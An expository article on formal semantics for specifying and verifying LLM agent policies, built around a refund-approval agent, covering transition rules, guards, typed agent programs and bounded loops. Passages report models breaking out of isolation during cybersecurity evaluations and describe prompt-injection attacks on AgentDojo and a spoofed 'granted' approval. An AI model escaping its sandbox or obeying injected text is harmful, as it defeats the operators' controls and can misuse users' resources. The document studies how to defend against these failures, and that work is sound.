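# Formal semantics for specifying and auditing the behaviour of AI agent policies

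## What a policy is and what it means to define its behaviour exactly

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as looking up records, sending messages, running code or paying out money. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has seen and done so far. A *formal semantics* gives such a rule an exact mathematical meaning.

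Computer scientists developed formal semantics for programming languages in the 1960s and 1970s because they wanted to prove facts about programs, which requires a precise definition of what a program does. Agents create a similar need. Suppose a shop promises that its agent never refunds a large order without a manager's approval. Anyone who wants to prove that promise, test it or check it against the agent's logs must first define what counts as the agent's behaviour and what would count as a breach. This is harder for an agent than for a classical program. A patient reader can work out what a classical program does from the code its programmer wrote, but nobody can work out a language model's decisions in that way from the numbers that training produced. The semantics of an agent therefore has to cover a system that is part program and part trained network.

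### Two meanings of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a "policy" is a decision rule. In ordinary English, it is a rule set by an institution. An agent can therefore follow its own decision rule exactly and still violate a company's policy. Writers on agents use both senses, sometimes in the same paper. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) uses "Policy LLM" for the component that proposes the next action and "policy exception" for a request to be exempted from the rules.

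*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) uses "orchestration policy" for the logic that turns a model's output into the system's next state, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses "harness policy" for something similar. From here on, *policy* means only the agent's decision rule, and *rule set* means the constraints that people impose on the agent.

The decision rule has a compact definition. Let a *history* h be everything the agent has received and done up to the present step. A policy π gives each available action a a probability π(a | h), and for every history these probabilities add up to one. The agent acts by drawing an action at random according to them. (A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is the special case in which one action has probability one.)

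Two runs from the same starting point can therefore differ even though the agent has not changed. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), if the model and the surrounding software stay fixed and the workspace is a fresh copy, a rerun applies the same mapping with a new random draw. The function π also has a value for every possible history, including the great majority that no run will ever produce, so a log of past runs is only a sample from it.

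### The parts of an agent

The *model* is the trained network. It takes a text, the prompt, and returns another text, the completion. One such query is a *model call*. The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model that builds prompts, parses replies, calls tools and repeats these steps. The *tools* are the functions through which the agent acts, such as a database query or a payment. The *environment* is everything the tools act on, including the order records, the payment system and the manager who answers requests.

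Papers divide the harness into components differently. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists six runtime components. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight and explicitly excludes the model's weights, its training data and the target environment. Its most useful distinction here is between operational knowledge and permissions. Operational knowledge is the standing instructions that the model reads, such as "ask a manager before refunding more than $100". These instructions influence the model but don't enforce anything. A mandatory check must be enforced in code, outside the model's discretion. Such a check, which must pass before a tool call takes effect, is called a *guard*.

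O'Connor's formal definition shows how the written and the learned parts combine. An "agentic machine" consists of a set of states, a prompt function that turns each state into a prompt, and a harness function that takes a state and a completion and yields the next state (or a halt, or a computation that never finishes). The language model sits outside the machine and maps prompts to completions, possibly at random. With this division one can write the policy out in terms of its parts. Let p(h) be the prompt that the harness builds from history h, and M(c | p(h)) the probability that the model answers it with completion c. Then

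π(a | h) = Σ M(c | p(h)),

where the sum runs over all completions c that the harness turns into action a. Thousands of differently worded replies may end in the same refund call, and their probabilities add up. (A reply that the harness cannot parse also needs a place in the list of actions, say as "do nothing and try again".)

The model and the harness together determine the policy, so an audit report that names only the model does not identify the policy. If an engineer shortens the prompt by dropping old messages, p changes, and so does π, although the model is the same. If the engineer adds a guard, M stays the same, but completions that used to end in a forbidden refund now end in a blocked call. These effects can be large. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 169 software-repair tasks in which a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72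 with the same model and tasks. They also cite a result from OpenAI, whose models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the models' propensity to compromise systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. That figure comes from the developer and holds for that one evaluation.

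People wrote the harness, and usually the tools, so the methods of classical semantics apply to them directly. Training produced the model. A person writes the prompt, but its effect on actions depends on the trained network. The environment can include people, such as a manager, whose behaviour nobody can define. A semantics therefore has to include an *environment model*, a mathematical description of how the world responds to each action, and any result depends on that description being right.

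The boundary between the written and learned parts of a policy is also shifting. Developers train models together with particular harnesses, and coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code. In O'Connor's system, the model's completion is the program that determines what happens next, and the fixed code only executes it.

No rule determines the result of a model call, and three recent formalisms treat the call differently. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats the model as an arbitrary function. A theorem proved this way holds whatever the model answers, but it can't establish how often something happens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) assumes that the replies follow a fixed probability distribution. This gives probabilities a meaning, but somebody has to defend the assumption for a live service. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, a small formal language for describing agents, works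 with the model at temperature zero, the setting that removes random choice between words, and assumes that each call returns one determinate string. That assumption is probably too strong, because *Inference after coding agents* lists other sources of randomness in running a model.

### The refund agent

One small example is enough to try out every style of semantics. A customer wants a refund for a $150 order. The shop's rules require a manager's approval for any refund above $100. The agent can ask for approval, issue the refund, or stop, which ends the run without a refund. Its behaviour depends on whether it has approval.

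| Situation | Action | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Ask for approval | 0.7 | Granted (0.5): approval. Refused (0.5): still no approval |
| No approval | Refund | 0.1 | Refunded, in breach of the rule set |
| No approval | Stop | 0.2 | Stopped |
| Approval | Refund | 0.9 | Refunded |
| Approval | Stop | 0.1 | Stopped |

The numbers are invented. Those in the third column are the policy, while the even odds of a grant or a refusal are part of the environment model. Retraining the agent's model would change the policy's numbers, and a stricter manager would lower the odds of a grant. The harness has no guard, so it passes every refund call to the payment tool, which always works.

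The system has four states: no approval, approval, refunded and stopped. The agent breaks the rule if it issues a refund without a manager's approval, moving directly from "no approval" to "refunded". The order ends as "refunded" whether or not a manager approved, so detecting a violation requires checking the path to that state.

This four-state table is a simplification, because a real language-model policy depends on the whole history. In the table, the agent asks again with probability 0.7 whether it has been refused once or twenty times. A real model might become more likely to give up, or to go ahead anyway, as refusals accumulate, and its choice could depend on the wording of the refusal or how angry the customer sounded. Treating every history as a separate state would make the description exact, but no state would ever recur and the table would be infinite.

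### Three ways to define a meaning

An *operational* semantics defines behaviour as steps. Plotkin gave the approach its standard form in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, lecture notes from Aarhus University that appeared in 1981. He starts from a transition system, which is a set of configurations (program plus data) and a relation that links each configuration to those that can follow it. A label on a transition can record which action took place. For the refund agent, a granted request leads from "no approval" to "approval". Aceto, Fokkink and Verhoef (1999), in *Structural Operational Semantics*, trace the advocacy of stepwise definitions back to John McCarthy. Plotkin (2004), in *The origins of structural operational semantics*, dates the development of his own version to the early 1970s and credits many people.

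The size of a step is a matter of judgement, as Plotkin noted, because one transition at a given level may consist of many at a finer level. In the refund example above, the agent's request and the manager's answer form a single step. Liu splits one turn of an agent into seven phases: calling the model, parsing the reply, choosing a tool, calling the tool, formatting the result, updating memory and testing whether to halt. An investigator who suspects that the harness misread a reply needs this finer division.

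In a *denotational* semantics, each part of a program stands for a mathematical object, and the meaning of the whole is built from the meanings of its parts. *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (Scott and Strachey, 1971) explains this with binary numerals. The strings 001101 and 1101 both stand for the number thirteen, and a short list of equations maps any string to its number. A command stands for a function from states to states, and two commands in sequence stand for the first function followed by the second. These meanings don't depend on how a machine carries out the commands, so two programs that give the same result for every input have the same meaning, even if their code differs.

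This style describes what the whole system computes. For the refund agent, it gives a function from the starting situation to a probability distribution over the possible endings, since the agent's actions are random. Two vendors' harnesses could differ in every line and still give the same function, and a buyer who cares only about outcomes could swap one for the other. Because the agent may ask again and again, the function has to be a fixed point, meaning a solution of an equation in which the function itself appears.

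*Axiomatic* semantics takes a third route and gives a program's meaning through the assertions that one can prove about it. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart. For every command he then required a proof that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out will be true as well. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over from flowcharts to program text, with full credit to Floyd. In today's notation his basic claim is the triple {P} C {Q}: if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. An example is

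{a manager has approved the order} issue the refund {the order has an approved refund}.

A triple gives the condition that someone must establish before the command runs and what they can rely on if they do. It leaves out how the command works and how likely each outcome is. Nobody can establish the required condition for the unguarded refund agent, because its policy sometimes issues the refund from "no approval".

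Because of the condition "and C finishes", a program that loops for ever satisfies every triple. Hoare acknowledged that his axioms give no basis for proving that a program ends. Floyd proved termination separately, by finding a quantity that decreases with each step and cannot decrease for ever. No such quantity exists for the refund agent, because a refusal leaves its state unchanged.

### What people ask of an agent

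A semantics defines what an agent does, a *specification* defines what people want it to do, and verification compares the two. Both refer to *traces*, which are recorded sequences of events, each from a single run. In one trace, for example, a customer asks for a refund, the agent requests approval, the manager refuses, the agent requests approval again, the manager grants it, and the agent issues the refund. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the usual formulation of the verification task, which is to determine whether an agent's sequence of actions satisfies a given formal property. The evidence that could establish this depends on the kind of property.

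"The agent never issues a refund above $100 without approval" is a *safety property*, which means that any violation shows in some finite part of a trace. Once the agent has issued the unapproved refund, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Safety properties are therefore well suited to checking by a program that watches a run as it unfolds. Dantas and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any formula about the order of events that a plan's finite trace has to satisfy, so a "safety" result in this literature may concern a broader class of properties.

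Safety properties alone are not enough, because an agent that stops immediately never issues an improper refund but also never helps a customer. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "Every customer eventually gets a refund or a clear refusal". No finite part of a run can violate this property, since the answer might still come at the next step. Engineers often replace "eventually" with a limit such as "within twenty steps", which turns the requirement into a safety property that a log can show was violated. But stopping the agent at the limit doesn't ensure that the customer gets an answer. Liu proves that an agent loop with a maximum number of steps always ends, provided each model and tool call ends, but he distinguishes a loop that ends because the agent declared itself finished from one that ends because it ran out of steps.

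Other requirements are *quantitative properties*, such as "at most one run in a thousand ends in an unapproved refund" or a ceiling on expected cost. A single trace can neither prove nor refute such a property, because it concerns the distribution of runs. Dantas and colleagues use the *safe success rate*, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without violating the safety property. In one study they review, of agents handling customer transactions, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A shop that tracked only the share of blocked actions would have missed this problem. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication.

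Some promises, called *hyperproperties*, concern how several runs compare. Examples are "The agent treats two customers with identical orders alike, whatever their names" and "Hidden text in an email does not change who receives the refund". Each run can look faultless until it is compared with another. If the policy is random, two runs are too few, because the agent may have approved one customer and turned away the other by chance, so the tester has to compare probabilities. Ordinary logs seldom contain the matched pairs needed for this, so the tester has to produce them.

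### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies a property that is false of the system as modelled. It is *complete* if it certifies every property that is true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Floyd already had both ideas, under the names "consistent" and "complete". He wrote that a semantic definition must be consistent, and that completeness is preferable but not always possible.

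Most tools give up completeness to keep soundness. For example, a checker might pass an agent only if its code has a guard in front of the refund tool. If the guard works, the checker is sound for the approval rule, but it is incomplete because it also rejects an unguarded agent whose model happens never to try an unapproved refund. LLM agents require further compromises. Dantas and colleagues found no single approach that is sound and complete, scales to realistic systems, preserves the intended meaning of the requirements and leaves the agent useful.

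When a guarantee about an agent fails in practice, the cause tends to be a gap between the agent and the agent "as modelled", and Liu measured one such gap. His tool reads an agent's configuration file, which sets its model, prompt, tools and step limit, and reports structural errors such as a loop with no way to finish. He proves the tool sound, meaning that every error it reports is a real defect under his semantics. (This is the opposite direction from a verifier's soundness, so an agent whose configuration produces no error reports may still refund without approval.) The tool reported at least one error in 94.1% of 835 configurations from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu then checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, leaving out one framework that keeps its tool definitions in code by design. Of these, 27 were genuine. In the other 23, the missing piece was present in Python code or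 an environment variable that the tool had not read. The theorem still held, because it covered only the configuration file, which was only part of the agent. When Liu extended the tool to read the Python code as well, 22 of the 23 false alarms went away.

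## Operational semantics: the policy as a sequence of steps

Liu's checker compares a configuration file with a set of rules for what an agent does next. Such a set of rules is an operational semantics. The rules, called *transition rules*, connect configurations in Plotkin's sense, which are complete snapshots of a run rather than files of settings. A run is a sequence of configurations in which each step is permitted by at least one rule.

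### Rules for the refund agent

The refund agent needs a fifth configuration, "waiting", in addition to its four states, to separate its request from the manager's answer. Seven rules describe the agent completely. Each arrow is labelled with the name of an event and its probability.

```
no approval  --ask, 0.7-->      waiting
no approval  --refund, 0.1-->   refunded
no approval  --stop, 0.2-->     stopped
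waiting      --granted, 0.5-->  approval
waiting      --refused, 0.5-->  no approval
approval     --refund, 0.9-->   refunded
approval     --stop, 0.1-->     stopped
```

Computer scientists call this a *labelled transition system*. An outside observer sees the labels, such as "ask" and "refund", but not the internal configurations. Here the labels are enough to detect a breach of the approval rule, since a "refund" with no "granted" before it can only have started from "no approval".

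These seven rules apply unconditionally. Other rules have conditions, which are usually written above a line, with the conclusion below it. The next two rules combine single steps into complete runs. In them, r is a final configuration ("refunded" or "stopped"), and the double arrow represents a whole sequence of events.

```
---------------------
r ==no events, 1==> r

s --a, p--> s'      s' ==t, q==> r
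----------------------------------
s ==a then t, p × q==> r
```

The first rule has no conditions, because a finished run needs no further events. Under the second rule, if event a leads from s to s' with probability p, and the sequence t leads from s' to the end with probability q, then a followed by t leads from s to the end with probability p × q. For example, in one run the agent asks, the manager refuses, the agent asks again, the manager agrees and the agent pays. The derivation of this run starts from its end and works backwards.

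| From | Events still to come | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| refunded | none | 1 |
| approval | refund | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| waiting | granted, refund | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| no approval | ask, granted, refund | 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 |
| waiting | refused, ask, granted, refund | 0.5 × 0.315 = 0.1575 |
| no approval | ask, refused, ask, granted, refund | 0.7 × 0.1575 = 0.11025 |

About one run in nine follows exactly these steps. The derivation has the same form for a real language-model policy, but each of the agent's factors is π(a | h) with a longer history h than the last, so the two factors that are both 0.7 here may differ.

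The single arrows form a *small-step* semantics and the double arrows a *big-step* one. Big-step rules are shorter and closer to the code of an interpreter, but they only relate the start of a run to its final result. If the manager refuses forever and the agent never gives up, the run has infinitely many small steps and no big-step result. A run that gets stuck because no rule fits, for instance when the manager replies "call me", also has no big-step result. The small-step rules distinguish these two failures, because the stuck run stops after finitely many steps. Liu gives λ_A rules of both kinds, and the big-step rule he prints for a tool-using loop applies only if the model ends the loop within the step limit. A run that the limit cuts off has small steps to its end but no result under that rule.

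### A step whose result is left open

The seven rules contain the model's probabilities, which nobody can write down for a real model. The usual solution is to write exact rules for the harness and let the model's reply be any text. The harness below is for the refund agent, with a guard added. A configuration now consists of what the harness is doing and the history h.

```
call    <call, h>    --reply c-->  <read c, h>           for every text c
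ask     <read c, h>  --ask-->      <wait, h + ask>       if c parses as a request for approval
answer  <wait, h>    --x-->        <call, h + x>         where x is "granted" or "refused"
pay     <read c, h>  --refund-->   <done, h + refund>    if c parses as a refund and h contains "granted"
block   <read c, h>  --blocked-->  <call, h + blocked>   if c parses as a refund and h lacks "granted"
stop    <read c, h>  --stop-->     <done, h + stop>      if c parses as anything else
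```

Only the first rule involves the model, and it permits every reply. The other five are ordinary program logic.

We can prove by induction on steps that in every configuration a run of this agent can reach, every "refund" in the history comes after a "granted". The claim holds at the start, when the history contains only the customer's request. Suppose it holds before some step. Five of the six rules add no refund, so they can't make it false. The "pay" rule does add one, but it applies only if "granted" is already in the history. The claim therefore holds after every step, for every model, including one an attacker controls.

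The proof depends on the fact that only the "answer" rule writes "granted" into the history. If the real harness stored customers' messages in a form indistinguishable from the manager's, a customer could type "granted" and get paid. The proof would still be correct, but the rules would no longer describe the real harness. The proof also does not show that the agent is useful, since a model that keeps trying to pay without approval will alternate between "call" and "block" forever.

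Formalisms differ in where they keep the open replies. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) puts them in a single sequence, the "oracle trace". A run takes the next element of the sequence whenever it needs something that its state does not determine, so fixing the sequence fixes the run. The sequence contains the model's outputs, random numbers, decisions by human counsellors, clock readings and the order in which agents take turns.

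*Language-Based Agent Control* treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. The paper calls randomness irrelevant to the properties it studies and suggests storing and reusing earlier answers where determinism matters. *The LLMbda Calculus* numbers the calls, so the same prompt can get a different answer on a later call.

None of this affects the induction above, which permits every reply at every call, but it matters once someone assigns probabilities to the replies. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) considers a program that sends its queries to a system which is itself an agent, with memory and tools. The reply can depend on that system's hidden state and environment as well as on the query. The system's behaviour depends on the query alone if it has only one hidden state, if the environment affects it only through the query's contents,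 and if its mechanism does not change between calls. A vendor who updates a hosted model during a long run breaks the last condition. A probability like 0.11025 is meaningful only if such conditions hold, at least approximately.

### Agents whose policies people wrote

Agent programming had operational semantics long before it had language models. Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as a language for belief-desire-intention agents, which keep explicit records of what they hold true and what they are trying to achieve. A configuration of such an agent contains its beliefs, a library of plans, the events that it has yet to deal with, and its intentions, which are plans in progress. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the beliefs and a body. Two plans would do for the refund agent:

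```
+!refund(Order) : not approved(Order) <- ask_manager(Order); !refund(Order).
+!refund(Order) : approved(Order)     <- pay(Order).
```

The first plan applies when the agent takes on the goal of refunding an order and does not believe that a manager has approved the refund. The agent then asks the manager and takes on the goal again. If the agent believes that a manager has approved the refund, the second plan applies and the agent pays it.

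The interpreter repeats a fixed cycle. It picks an event, finds the plans whose trigger matches, keeps those whose condition follows from the beliefs, adds one of them to the intentions and carries out one step of one intention. Rao left the choice of event, plan and intention to functions that the developer supplies. So these languages also left some choices open, but every choice was among plans that a person had written and another person could read.

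That made *model checking* possible. A model checker explores every configuration that a finite system can reach and, if a run violates a given formula, outputs that run. In 2003 Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and colleagues translated a finite-state version of AgentSpeak(L) into the input language of the Spin model checker. Louise Dennis, Fisher, Bordini and a colleague later extended a model checker for Java to handle agents written in several languages of this family. The formulas could mention beliefs and intentions as well as actions. For example, a model checker can test whether an AgentSpeak program satisfies "The agent never intends to pay for an order that it does not believe approved", because a belief is an entry in the configuration that the checker can look up.

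In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) complain mainly that an LLM agent has no explicit commitments, beliefs or intentions for a verifier to work with, so an agent that has followed a protocol so far may depart from it at the next turn. They propose rebuilding a formal state from the conversation. A verifying agent would record the dialogue as moves (open a topic, assert something, close), translate each assertion into logic, and test whether the result contradicts the protocol or the required properties.

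This is a position paper without experiments, and Nieves and colleagues list the reliable translation of free text into formal moves as an open problem. The method checks what an agent asserts, so an agent that made the right assertions but paid without approval would pass unless the payment were also treated as a move in the dialogue.

### λ_A, a language for agent loops

The more common response is to give up on the model's inner states and formalise the loop around it. Liu's λ_A is the most developed language of this kind among the recent proposals discussed here. It extends the typed lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which "λx. e" denotes the function that takes x and returns e. Five of its constructs are basic: a model call (`lam`), a tool call (`tool`), a loop with at most n rounds (`fix_n`), a memory (`mem`) and a random choice. The others, such as branching on a label,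 chaining and guards, are conveniences that one could define from the rest. In this language, the unguarded refund agent with a limit of 20 rounds looks like this:

```
fix_20 (λs. λx. case (lam p θ x) of
                  ask    => tool[manager] » s
                  refund => tool[pay]
                  stop   => id)
```

Here x is the text so far, p the system prompt and θ the model's settings. The sign » feeds one result into the next function, `id` returns its input unchanged, and s is the loop's name for itself, so the "ask" branch consults the manager and goes round again. (The term omits the parser that turns the model's reply into one of the three labels.) Liu sketches translations of this sort for five common ways of building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Two rules govern the loop:

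```
fix_0 e v  -->  v
fix_n e v  -->  e (λx. fix_(n-1) e x) v        for n > 0
```

If rounds remain, the loop runs its body e on the input v and passes the body a copy of the loop with one fewer round. If none remain, it returns its input. The counter n is the decreasing quantity that Floyd's method requires and that the original refund agent lacked. Liu's introduction instead describes `fix_0` as a term that gets stuck, but the proofs use the rule above. Under that rule, a run cut off by the limit returns its latest text like any other result, so a caller needs a separate signal to tell whether the run was cut off.

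The central theorem is *type safety*. A type describes what kind of input a term takes and what kind of output it gives. Liu proves that a well-typed term that is not yet a final value can always take another step, unless a guard has failed, and that a step never changes a term's type. Together, these two lemmas imply that evaluation never reaches an undefined situation. This is a useful guarantee for software, but it only weakly constrains an agent's conduct, because almost everything in λ_A has the type "text in, text out". For example, the refund agent above is type-safe, but from its first configuration it pays without approval one time in ten.

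Liu also checked the core of the theory in the proof assistant Coq, which verifies every step of a proof. The development has 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, with no unfinished proofs. It takes as an axiom that every model call and tool call returns a result, so it doesn't cover timeouts or rate limits.

### Where the λ_A theorems stop

The termination theorem has a flaw in its count. It states that `fix_n` ends after at most n unfoldings, an unfolding being one use of the second loop rule, and its proof assumes that the body calls the loop at most once each time. The type that Liu's proof assigns to loop bodies does not enforce this. Consider the body

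```
λs. λx. s (s x)
```

which has the required type and calls the loop twice. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings, then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2 × U(n−1), which gives U(n) = 2^n − 1. Three rounds produce 7 unfoldings and twenty produce 1,048,575. The loop still ends, because each inner call has fewer rounds left.

However, the cost can exceed the bound that Liu derives from the theorem, which is n times the price of the run's most expensive call. By that bound, 20 rounds at one cent per call cost at most $0.20, but if the doubling body contains one model call, the run costs $10,485.75. Such a body is plausible, since an agent that splits a task in two and gives each half to a copy of itself has this shape. An ordinary tool loop calls itself at most once per round, so the bound on rounds holds for it. A typing rule that allowed only one use of s in each branch would rule out the bad cases.

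The machine-checked proof may not share the flaw. Its termination theorem may state only that the loop ends, or its definitions may restrict self-calls in ways the printed rules do not. Liu promises to provide the repository's address on publication. In any case, Liu's list of machine-checked results includes type safety and termination but not the cost bound or the soundness of the checker.

Even for ordinary loops, the cost theorem needs a correction. Its proof assumes one call per round, but each round consists of a model call and then a tool call. In the validation, Liu counts two calls per round for the tool-using agents, which raises the ceiling for 20 rounds to 40 calls, or $0.40 at the same price. The research agent he measured made 15 calls, which is below both 20 and 40. For loops that call themselves once, a bound that included the cost of one model call and one tool call per round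 would be correct.

The theorems also assume that the model runs at temperature zero. Liu defends this assumption with a survey in which 72% of the configuration files that set a temperature set it to 0.3 or less. But that range includes temperatures above zero, and the production agent at the start of his paper runs at 0.7. Under this assumption, the refund agent would do the same thing every time in the same situation, and nothing would correspond to the figure 0.11025. Liu leaves the version with probability distributions to future work.

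### The checker on real configuration files

Liu reports at least one error in 94.1% of the 835 files and calls these files "structurally incomplete", meaning that they do not form a complete λ_A term on their own. He stresses that an incomplete file is not necessarily faulty. CrewAI, the framework he left out of his hand check, accounts for 441 of the 835 files, and nearly all of these look incomplete by design. The most common error, found in 483 files, was the lack of a tool for ending the loop. When Liu refined the rule for this error to recognise other ways of stopping, he found that 300 of the 483 files rely on the framework and 95 on a step limit. The other 88, about one in ten of the whole collection, have no visible way to stop.

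The second most common error was an empty system prompt, reported in 282 files. Liu argues that an empty prompt leaves the model's behaviour undefined, but his own rule for model calls returns some text for any prompt, and the model still receives the user's message. In the sample he checked by hand, only 11 of 28 reports of this error were genuine.

Across the whole sample of 50, the tool's precision (the share of reported errors that are real) was 54% on configuration files alone, with a 95% interval from 40% to 67%. With the Python code included, precision was 96% on that sample and 100% on a larger one of 175. The 100% is less reliable than it looks, because Liu judged errors in the larger sample's CrewAI files from general knowledge of the framework and did not inspect each file. He also planted 42 faults in ten working files, and the tool found all of them without a false alarm, which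 confirms that it applies its rules correctly. Nobody has yet measured whether those rules identify the faults that hurt users.

### Agents that write typed programs

λ_A checks the program around the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* also checks what the model produces. In this design the model replies with a program in Haskell, a language whose types record a program's side effects as well as its data. The harness asks for a program of a particular type, and a type checker rejects anything else before it runs.

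Suppose the shop defines a type `Approval` and hides its constructor, so that the only way to get a value of this type is to call the function that requests the manager's approval. The payment function requires an `Approval` as input. The model can still write any program with loops, sorting and calls to further agents, but the type checker will reject one that pays without asking, so enforcing the rule does not depend on the model's memory. An agent could still use the same approval to pay twice. The paper mentions linear types, which limit how often a program may use a value, as a possible extension for one-time permissions.

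The paper starts from an ordinary typed language L and adds one construct, a call to an agent that should return a program of type t. The step rule for this call queries the model. If the reply has type t, the call becomes that program, and otherwise it becomes the value "nothing". Each call also carries a limit on how deeply agents may call further agents. The paper proves that any property L's type system guarantees for the tool calls of all well-typed programs also holds for well-typed programs that contain agent calls.

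The proof replaces every agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the reply and runs it. It then shows by induction on the depth limit that the new program makes exactly the same tool calls as the old one. Since the new program belongs to L, the old guarantee applies. The theorem only carries over existing guarantees, so the agent may still make a bad refund if the shop's types allow it.

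The researchers tested the typed rules on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers use planted text to try to take over an agent. The models resisted all the standard attacks without the rules, so the researchers simulated the worst case by forcing the agents that read planted text to carry out the attacker's instructions. Without the rules, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules, none of 2,940 succeeded, although the benchmark had scored 29 as successes, which the researchers overruled after reviewing each one. But the agents completed only 40–48% of their tasks with the rules, against 67–76% without, because the rules also blocked legitimate actions. The rules interfered less in a second experiment, a literature search where the types admitted only database records. The agent invented none of its 925 citations, while a conventional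 agent got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

### Bounds on attempts and spending

A limit on rounds works for a single loop, but many deployed systems chain several loops, and a late failure can send the work back to an earlier stage. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove a bound for this case. Their basic unit consists of a worker (the agent), a budget and a *gate*, a separate program that checks the finished work and that the worker cannot modify. The gate runs after each attempt, unlike a guard, which acts before a tool call takes effect. The loop runs the worker, then the gate, and repeats until the gate accepts or the loop has used its m attempts.

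When several loops form a chain or a network, a *repair* reopens a finished stage and everything that depends on it, and restores their budgets. That breaks the simple argument, because the number of remaining attempts can go up again. The proof therefore tracks a pair: first the number of repairs left for the whole system, then the number of attempts left. Each attempt lowers the second number. Each repair raises the second but lowers the first, and since the first number takes priority, the pair as a whole always decreases. If stage v has a budget of m_v attempts and the system allows R repairs, the total is at most

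(R + 1) × Σ m_v.

Three stages with budgets of 3, 4 and 5 attempts and two permitted repairs can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, and an operator can calculate this before starting the run. The repair limit R must be one number for the entire system. If each stage had its own limit, two stages could reopen each other for ever, each with repairs left on its own counter.

An attempt can contain any number of model calls, so this formula does not limit spending. Bhardwaj and colleagues add a declared ceiling that the harness enforces both during and between attempts. Part of the ceiling is reserved so that an agent that reaches the limit can still write a handover. The one exception is that the harness never interrupts a gate, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. A run can therefore exceed its time limit by the length of one check.

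The paper acknowledges that termination guarantees little. One of its loops used up its whole budget on every run and stopped as the theorem predicts, but achieved nothing because the agent process was returning empty output. The paper also reports six cases in which a limit was written down but no code enforced it. A proof about transition rules applies to a harness only to the extent that the harness follows those rules.

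### Executable rules and named events

Running the rules themselves is one way to check whether a harness follows them. The interpreter behind *The LLMbda Calculus* is written in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, and takes model replies from either a stored list or a live service. A tester can give the same stored replies to an interpreter like this and to the production harness, then compare the two sequences of events. The first difference indicates either a bug in the harness or a mistake in the rules. Using stored replies removes the model's randomness from the test, so failures are repeatable.

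Writing out the rules can improve a test suite. When Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote out their repair procedure line by line, they found that the termination proof relied on three conditions in the code and that their tests covered only one. They added tests, then deleted each condition to see whether the tests would detect the change. Without the condition that counts repairs from the permanent record, the test ran forever instead of failing, as expected from the termination theorem.

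The labels on the arrows help auditors by fixing in advance which events a log must distinguish. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses five labels, including two for different kinds of read, one for a tool call with its arguments, and one for internal steps. The paper defines a reference agent that only follows its plan, and an LLM agent that can either take the plan's next step or make a call injected by an attacker. An injected call leaves the agent's place in the plan unchanged, so it is a labelled event that no step of the plan accounts for. An auditor can look for such calls only if someone has written down the plan and the log records tool calls, with their arguments, separately from the model's text.

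## Denotational semantics: the policy as a mathematical function

The transition rules give the probability of a single run, such as 0.11025 for the run in which the manager refuses once and then agrees. A shop is more likely to ask how often its agent issues an unapproved refund by any route. The agent's *denotation* gives this frequency, because it maps each starting situation to a probability distribution over endings. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) describes the operational view as local and the denotational view as global, with a program acting as an operator that transforms distributions.

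### Kernels and the closed loop

A *Markov kernel* k from a set X to a set Y assigns each x in X a probability distribution over Y, and k(y | x) is the probability of y given x. A policy is a kernel from histories to actions, the model is a kernel from prompts to completions, and an environment model is a kernel from a situation and an action to the next situation. An ordinary function also counts, as a kernel that puts probability one on a single output. (Outcomes that form a continuum require integrals. One can list all texts and tool calls one by one, so sums are enough here.)

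Two kernels compose if the outputs of the first are inputs of the second:

(ℓ ∘ k)(z | x) = Σ ℓ(z | y) × k(y | x),

where the sum runs over every intermediate result y. The earlier formula π(a | h) = Σ M(c | p(h)) is an example. The prompt builder, the model and the parser are three kernels in a row, and only the model is random.

A guard doesn't fit into this simple chain, because it needs the history as well as the completion. The harness therefore has to copy the history and carry one copy past the model. Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, joins a policy to its environment in the same way. The policy draws an action a from one copy of the current state s, and the environment kernel E receives the action and the other copy. This gives a kernel from states to states, the *closed loop*:

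P(s′ | s) = Σ E(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s).

For the refund agent, the closed loop is a small table. Each row gives the probabilities of what can happen after one decision, including how the manager answers if the agent asked for approval.

| From | No approval | Approval | Refunded in breach | Refunded with approval | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

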